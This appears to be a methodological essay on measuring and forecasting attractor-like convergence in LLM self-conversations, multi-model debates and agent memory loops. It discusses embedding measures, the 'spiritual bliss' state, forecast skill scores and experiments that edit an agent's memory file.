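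A conversation can stay at a constant distance from its start without settling, just as someone can keep walking in a circle around a post. Kong and colleagues therefore also measured the range of meanings within equal amounts of text. It fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the runs, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.038. This supports convergence, although the decline is small.

Embedding distance may be a poor measure of how much nonsense texts differ. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold but reduced the average embedding distance between separate runs from 0.45 to 0.02. The text at temperature 2 was probably close to gibberish, and different kinds of gibberish may have similar embeddings.

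In another experiment, Kong and colleagues trained a model to produce more varied output. It began to repeat meaningless sequences, but different ones in each run, so the distance between runs increased. Nonsense therefore appeared as low diversity in one experiment and high diversity in another. They noticed the repetition by reading the transcripts and didn't count the greater distance as an improvement.

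None of the 13 kinds of remedy tested, including removing the long-term memory, reliably restored diversity. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could have missed moderate effects. A single model continuing from its own output showed the same early movement and later slowing, so the pattern doesn't seem to require a memory store or a conversation partner.

However, the models didn't all converge on the same place. Four models moved towards a more questioning style, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivist themes while GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualist ones. A classifier could still identify which model wrote a text late in a run. Since the researchers used the same embedding for every model, these differences must come from the models' text.

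### The "spiritual bliss" conversations

The best-known example is visible without an embedding. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report on pre-release testing, describes conversations between two copies of Claude with few or no instructions. In 90% to 100% of them, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

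A word count, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold or number of clusters, shows the same thing. In 200 conversations of 30 turns with Claude Opus 4, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

The description of a conversation's endpoint depends on the measure. If a conversation about a spiritual theme ends in almost empty messages, edit distance shows a fixed point, while a count of spiritual words falls towards zero, suggesting the theme has gone. Someone reading the whole transcript would probably see the silence as a continuation of the theme. All three measures show that something unusual has happened, but they give different results on whether the conversation is still in the same state.

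### What agreement between measures can establish

A score computed from a text by a fixed formula can give two different texts the same value, but it can't give one text two values. If the text state stops changing, every such score stops changing too. It follows that if even one of them keeps moving, the text hasn't settled. The growing vocabulary in the conversations of Kong and colleagues is enough to show this, whatever the embeddings suggest. (A language model used as a judge can break this rule, because it may rate the same text differently on two occasions.)

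The reverse doesn't hold, because ten scores can all settle while the text keeps changing in some way that none of them covers. Agreement among the scores therefore supports only the claim that the loop has settled in the respects they measure. This is often enough. An operator who cares about caution, for example, doesn't need the wording of the notes to stop changing if several good measures of caution have levelled off.

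Agreement is more convincing when the measures are likely to fail in different ways. Edit distance, a human reader and a test of the agent's actions have little in common, so an error in one is unlikely to appear in all three. Two embeddings may share more weaknesses, especially if trained on similar text. Kaplanski's definition of an attractor-like regime partly addresses this by requiring, as one of four criteria, that at least two of three embeddings place the loop in the same broad band for how often it returns to earlier positions.

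Even perfect agreement doesn't show that feedback caused the convergence. A model might give similar answers whenever it receives a certain prompt, whether or not it sees its earlier output. Kaplanski includes a comparison in which the model writes every step from the starting text alone. If those texts cluster as tightly as the loop's texts, the cluster reflects the model's usual answer rather than an effect of feedback that builds up over time.

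If many conversations reach the same theme, that is evidence of a large basin of attraction, but it doesn't show that the state would return after a disturbance. To test that, someone has to change the subject and see whether the theme comes back.

A pattern that doesn't depend on the measure may still depend on the tasks, the prompt or the update rule, so it may not belong to the model alone. Anthropic also found the "spiritual bliss" state in automated safety tests where Claude had a specific task or role, but it appeared within 50 turns in only about 13% of those conversations.

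## What the map can still predict, and how to test it

A map that holds only for one model, one set of tasks and one way of scoring can still be useful if its forecasts are right within those limits. The operator of the website agent may only need to know whether the caution score will rise or fall, or whether the effect of deleting a warning will wear off, rather than whether the score in session 30 will be 0.62 or 0.67. These rough forecasts require a less accurate map than exact scores do.

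### Five predictions and what would refute them

| Prediction | What it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| From a given start, the score moves in a known direction | A start far enough from a fixed point that noise rarely outweighs the pull | New runs from that start move the other way at least as often |
| Different starts end alike | All the starts lie in one basin, and all copies get similar tasks | The gap between groups of copies stops shrinking while it is still larger than chance |
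| The score recovers after a small edit | The edit leaves the score in the same basin | Edited copies still differ from unedited ones long after the predicted recovery |
| A large edit has a lasting effect | A second attractor, and an edit that carries the score across the boundary | Edited copies return to where they were |
| Some update rules preserve an edit longer than others | The same model, tasks and edit under each rule | The edit lasts equally long whether the software keeps or discards the text |

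All five also need approximate closure and a rule that stays the same for the length of the forecast.

The toy maps show how specific these predictions can be. The first map has its fixed point at 0.5. With added noise of standard deviation 0.05, an agent at 0.9 has a 95% chance of a lower score next session, but an agent at 0.55 has only a 58% chance, so the map is a poor predictor of direction near the fixed point. In this map, the effect of an edit halves in about three sessions, so the operator can plan when to check for recovery. In the second map, an edit that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4 should fade, while one that raises it to 0.6 should lead to 0.8.

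The prediction about update rules has the most direct support, since inserted text had much more effect in Kaplanski's loops when the software stored it than when the model saw it only once. The predictions about edits are harder to test because an edit's word count is a poor guide to its size. When about 40 tokens of text that fitted the conversation were inserted in his continuation loop, half of the runs finished in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins, although about 35% would have differed anyway. With off-topic text, only 22–26% differed. But in a dialogue loop, 62% of runs ended differently after five tokens of off-topic text, and that figure also includes pairs that would have differed by chance.

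Content also mattered with much longer insertions. Kaplanski added 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to loops that kept their full history. When the added text consisted of different passages, 74–79% of runs left their original cluster and were still outside it at the end, compared with 54–58% when it was one passage repeated. He suggests that repetition gives the model a clearer signal to recover from.

A map registers only how far an edit moves the score, so its forecasts of recovery depend on closure.

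### Debates between seven models

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for common endpoints in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. One participant was told to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Some debates paired two copies of one model, and others paired different models from a group of seven. The participants had no long-term memory, so the text state was their instructions and the conversation.

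The researchers embedded every reply and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, so a reply about zoos and a reply about taxes could end up at the same point if they were alike in other ways. They defined a debate's endpoint as the embedding of the final reply.

When models debated themselves, their paths started close together and then separated into regions typical of each model. The pattern was similar when both participants had a neutral role and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds.

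To measure how distinct the regions were, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the first model's endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. The scores include an eighth model, Claude Opus, which debated only itself, for ten turns.

Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as separation, but their formula can't give a score below 1. The distance between two sets of points includes the spread within each set, so the score works out as:

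score = 1 + (rival's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread

Two models with exactly the same distribution of endpoints would score 2. Even in Gemini Flash's score of 4.08, only 1.09 comes from the distance between its centre and that of the comparison model, GPT-4o mini. Another 1.99 comes from the spread of GPT-4o mini's endpoints, and the remaining 1 is present by construction.

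The models have different average endpoints. The squared distance between the centres of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini is about 0.078, whereas variation among the 20 topics would produce only about 0.011 if the two models had the same true centre. For Nemotron, which has the lowest score, the figures are 0.115 and 0.022. The models' regions still overlap considerably. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the endpoints by model scored only 0.066 in a two-dimensional projection. Grouping them by topic scored −0.032.

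Knowing the model therefore helps to predict where a debate will end, but debates that start differently don't necessarily end alike. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics fell by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It rose by between 31% and 51% for GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku and Nemotron, and more than doubled for Claude Opus. A loop with a fixed point could also spread out like this if the debates began closer together than noise normally keeps them, so the results for these five models don't rule out a pull toward a fixed point, but they aren't evidence of one either.

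### When different models meet

The mixed debates test whether a model's behaviour with itself helps predict its behaviour with a partner. For each topic, Ko and Geiping drew a line from the model's endpoint to its partner's, using the endpoint each reached when debating itself. Measured along this line, a pull of 0 means the model stayed at its own endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's. They also measured movement away from the line, as a multiple of the distance between the two endpoints. For comparison, they calculated how far from the line the model's self-debate endpoints on other topics would fall.

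| Model | Pull towards partner | Movement off the line | Comparison from other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 |

At least 98% of each model's endpoints had a pull between 0 and 1, so models usually moved part of the way towards their partners. They also moved off the line by 0.817 on average, but the comparison figure was 0.752, so most of this sideways movement is normal variation between topics. GPT-4.1 nano debated only one other model, GPT-4o mini, so its high pull may reflect that partner as much as nano itself.

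Some pull would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's debate with itself happens to end unusually far from the partner's endpoint, a new debate would probably end closer to it, whoever the partner was. Ko and Geiping don't report how much pull chance alone would produce, but their published spreads allow a rough upper limit, which treats all of a model's variation across topics as chance. For Gemini Flash paired with Claude Haiku, the limit is about 0.10 and the measured pull was at least 0.48, so Haiku did influence Gemini. For Nemotron paired with Gemini Flash, the limit is about 0.67, above Nemotron's average pull of 0.588, so its apparent openness to influence could be mostly noise.

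Another measure, which avoids this problem, compares the distance between the two endpoints of a mixed debate with the distance between the endpoints the same two models reach when each debates itself. If the models did not influence each other, these distances would be about equal on average. The endpoints of mixed debates were on average 23.6% closer together, but the effect ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash. It is therefore reasonable to predict that two models will become more alike on average, but this prediction is unreliable for a particular pair.

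### Endpoints of style more than of position

The embeddings don't show whether models moved towards their partners' opinions or only towards their writing style. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each reply for traits such as flattery and agreement. Claude Haiku stood out for commenting on the conversation itself, scoring 0.331 compared with 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Its partners also made more such comments than they did when debating themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two participants had really tested their agreement or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too.

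To track positions, the researchers asked each model after every turn to rate its agreement with six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whether they were told to support or oppose a proposal, and GPT models told to oppose one sometimes came to support it. Grok kept a strong position throughout. Grok models on opposite sides had similar embeddings by the end but still disagreed.

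The endpoints therefore mainly reflect style. Similar embeddings went with softer positions for Gemini and GPT, but not for Grok. Ko and Geiping averaged supporters and opponents before calculating the separation scores, so the scores couldn't have revealed a difference in position between the two roles. The questionnaire covered only stated positions, not actions. An operator who wants to forecast caution needs a score that measures caution, since an endpoint in a general-purpose embedding may predict little more than an agent's tone.

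### Comparing the map with a forecast of no change

Ko and Geiping described debates that had already finished. Dongre and colleagues likewise tested their fitted lines on the same conversations they used to fit them. A stricter test would be to forecast runs that were not used in the fitting.

The operator of the website agent would first choose the score, the tasks, the update rule and the length of the forecast. If the operator chose the score after seeing the results, one of the many possible scores would probably look predictable by luck. The operator might then run 40 copies of the agent for 20 sessions each, fit the map to 30 of them, and forecast the other ten from their starting scores. All sessions from a run should go into the same group. If they were split, the map could seem accurate because it had already been fitted to data from that run's notes.

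The forecasts then need something to beat. Weather forecasters use the word "skill" for this, which CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. One common reference is that nothing will change. With errors measured by mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and results, the formula is:

skill = 1 − MSE(map) / MSE(no change)

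A perfect forecast has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means that the map does no better than assuming the score will stay where it is, and a negative skill means that it does worse. Suppose the operator tests one map on ratings of the agent's notes and another on its actions, with these invented results:

| Score | MSE of the map | MSE of no change | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution in statements | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.6 |
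| Caution in behaviour | 0.012 | 0.010 | −0.2 |

The map for statements removes 60% of the error, but the map for behaviour makes worse forecasts than simply assuming that the agent will act as it does now. Reporting only the first result would overstate how well anyone can predict the agent.

Even a skill of 0.6 may come largely from noise. Suppose the agent's true caution is always 0.6, but each rating has a random error with a variance of 0.005. If we forecast that the next rating will equal the current one, the errors in both ratings contribute to the MSE, which is 0.010. If we forecast 0.6 every time, only the error in the next rating contributes, and the MSE is 0.005. Noise alone therefore gives the constant forecast a skill of 0.5 relative to the no-change forecast.

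Without reminders, the lines that Dongre and colleagues fitted explained 49.4% of the variance in turn-to-turn changes for both GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B, close to the 50% expected from independent draws around a fixed average.

The map should therefore also compete with a forecast of the average score in the fitting runs. If that forecast had an MSE of 0.005 for the agent's statements, the map's skill against it would be only 0.2. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference in skill scores*, considers both references, with "climatology" as the long-run average and "persistence" as no change. The weighted combination in his title can be written as:

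forecast = k × latest score + (1 − k) × average score

This is an iterated map with a slope of k and a fixed point at the average. Weather forecasters use this straight-line map as a baseline, while proponents of the predictive view treat it as a law of motion. A curved map with two basins justifies its extra complexity only if it predicts new runs better than the straight line does.

If copies of the agent that start from the same memory file and face the same tasks end up with scores whose variance is 0.003, no forecast made from that file can have an expected MSE below 0.003. The map's error of 0.004 would then be close to the best possible. But with only ten runs held back, two or three unusual ones could determine the measured skill. The operator can check this by recalculating the skill on many random samples of those runs, drawn with replacement.

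### Two edits with the same score

Undisturbed runs can hide a lack of closure, so the operator should also create two different memory files with the same score.

Medical research offers a precedent. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that researchers once used diets to change patients' total cholesterol and see how it affected heart disease. Some trials found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol combined two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects according to the American Heart Association. Two diets could therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on heart disease. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) reduces the problem to a simple model in which disease depends on the difference between LDL and HDL, while the coarser model contains only their sum.

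Suppose the website agent's caution score starts at its fixed point of 0.8 and the map has a slope of 0.8. The operator makes 100 copies of the agent and assigns them at random to two groups. The operator then removes warnings about deleting files from the memory files in one group, and warnings about refunds from those in the other, until every copy's score is 0.6. Several ratings of each file confirm that the scores match. All the copies are then given the same list of tasks, which includes deletions and refunds.

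The map predicts that both groups will recover to about 0.73 after five sessions. Suppose the first group reaches 0.73, because the agent soon makes a careless deletion and writes a new warning in response, but the second reaches only 0.63. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the difference is 0.01, so a gap of 0.10 is far too large to be chance. The map would then have failed, even if it had forecast undisturbed runs well.

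The operator should compare the two groups' full distributions of scores and their agents' actions. Equal averages wouldn't be enough for the map to pass, because one group might stay near 0.5 while the other split between 0.2 and 0.8.

The two groups could also stay alike because the agent ignores the notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested this by altering the stored experience of agents in four frameworks and checking whether their behaviour changed. The agents often failed to properly use lessons summarised from earlier tasks. The experiment therefore needs a third group whose notes are edited enough that its behaviour should change. If that group also acts as before, the match between the other two is not evidence about the score.

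If the groups do diverge, the operator can still save part of the map by specifying the edit more precisely. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that many combinations of components can produce the same total, which is why Spirtes and Scheines called the effect of changing a total "ambiguous" in 2004. It proposes stating how the intervention changes the components. For example, the operator could replace the ambiguous "lower caution to 0.6" with "delete the oldest warnings until the score is 0.6." Someone else can repeat that procedure, and a map fitted to its results might forecast them well.

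The procedure also has to specify who chooses the new text. An operator who writes the notes fixes the components directly. If the software instead rejects every file that doesn't score 0.6 and lets the agent try again, the agent's history still influences which notes it keeps. The two interventions could have different effects even with the same score.

A better score might remove the need for such detail, for example by rating caution about deletions and refunds separately. No general method for finding such variables in complex data existed when *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* appeared. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that the effect of changing a real-world summary often depends so heavily on how someone changes it that even a weak consistency condition may be hard to find. The equal-score experiment tests only one pair of memory-file edits at a time, so a success supports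 the map only for similar edits and tasks, although one clear failure is enough to refute the general claim.
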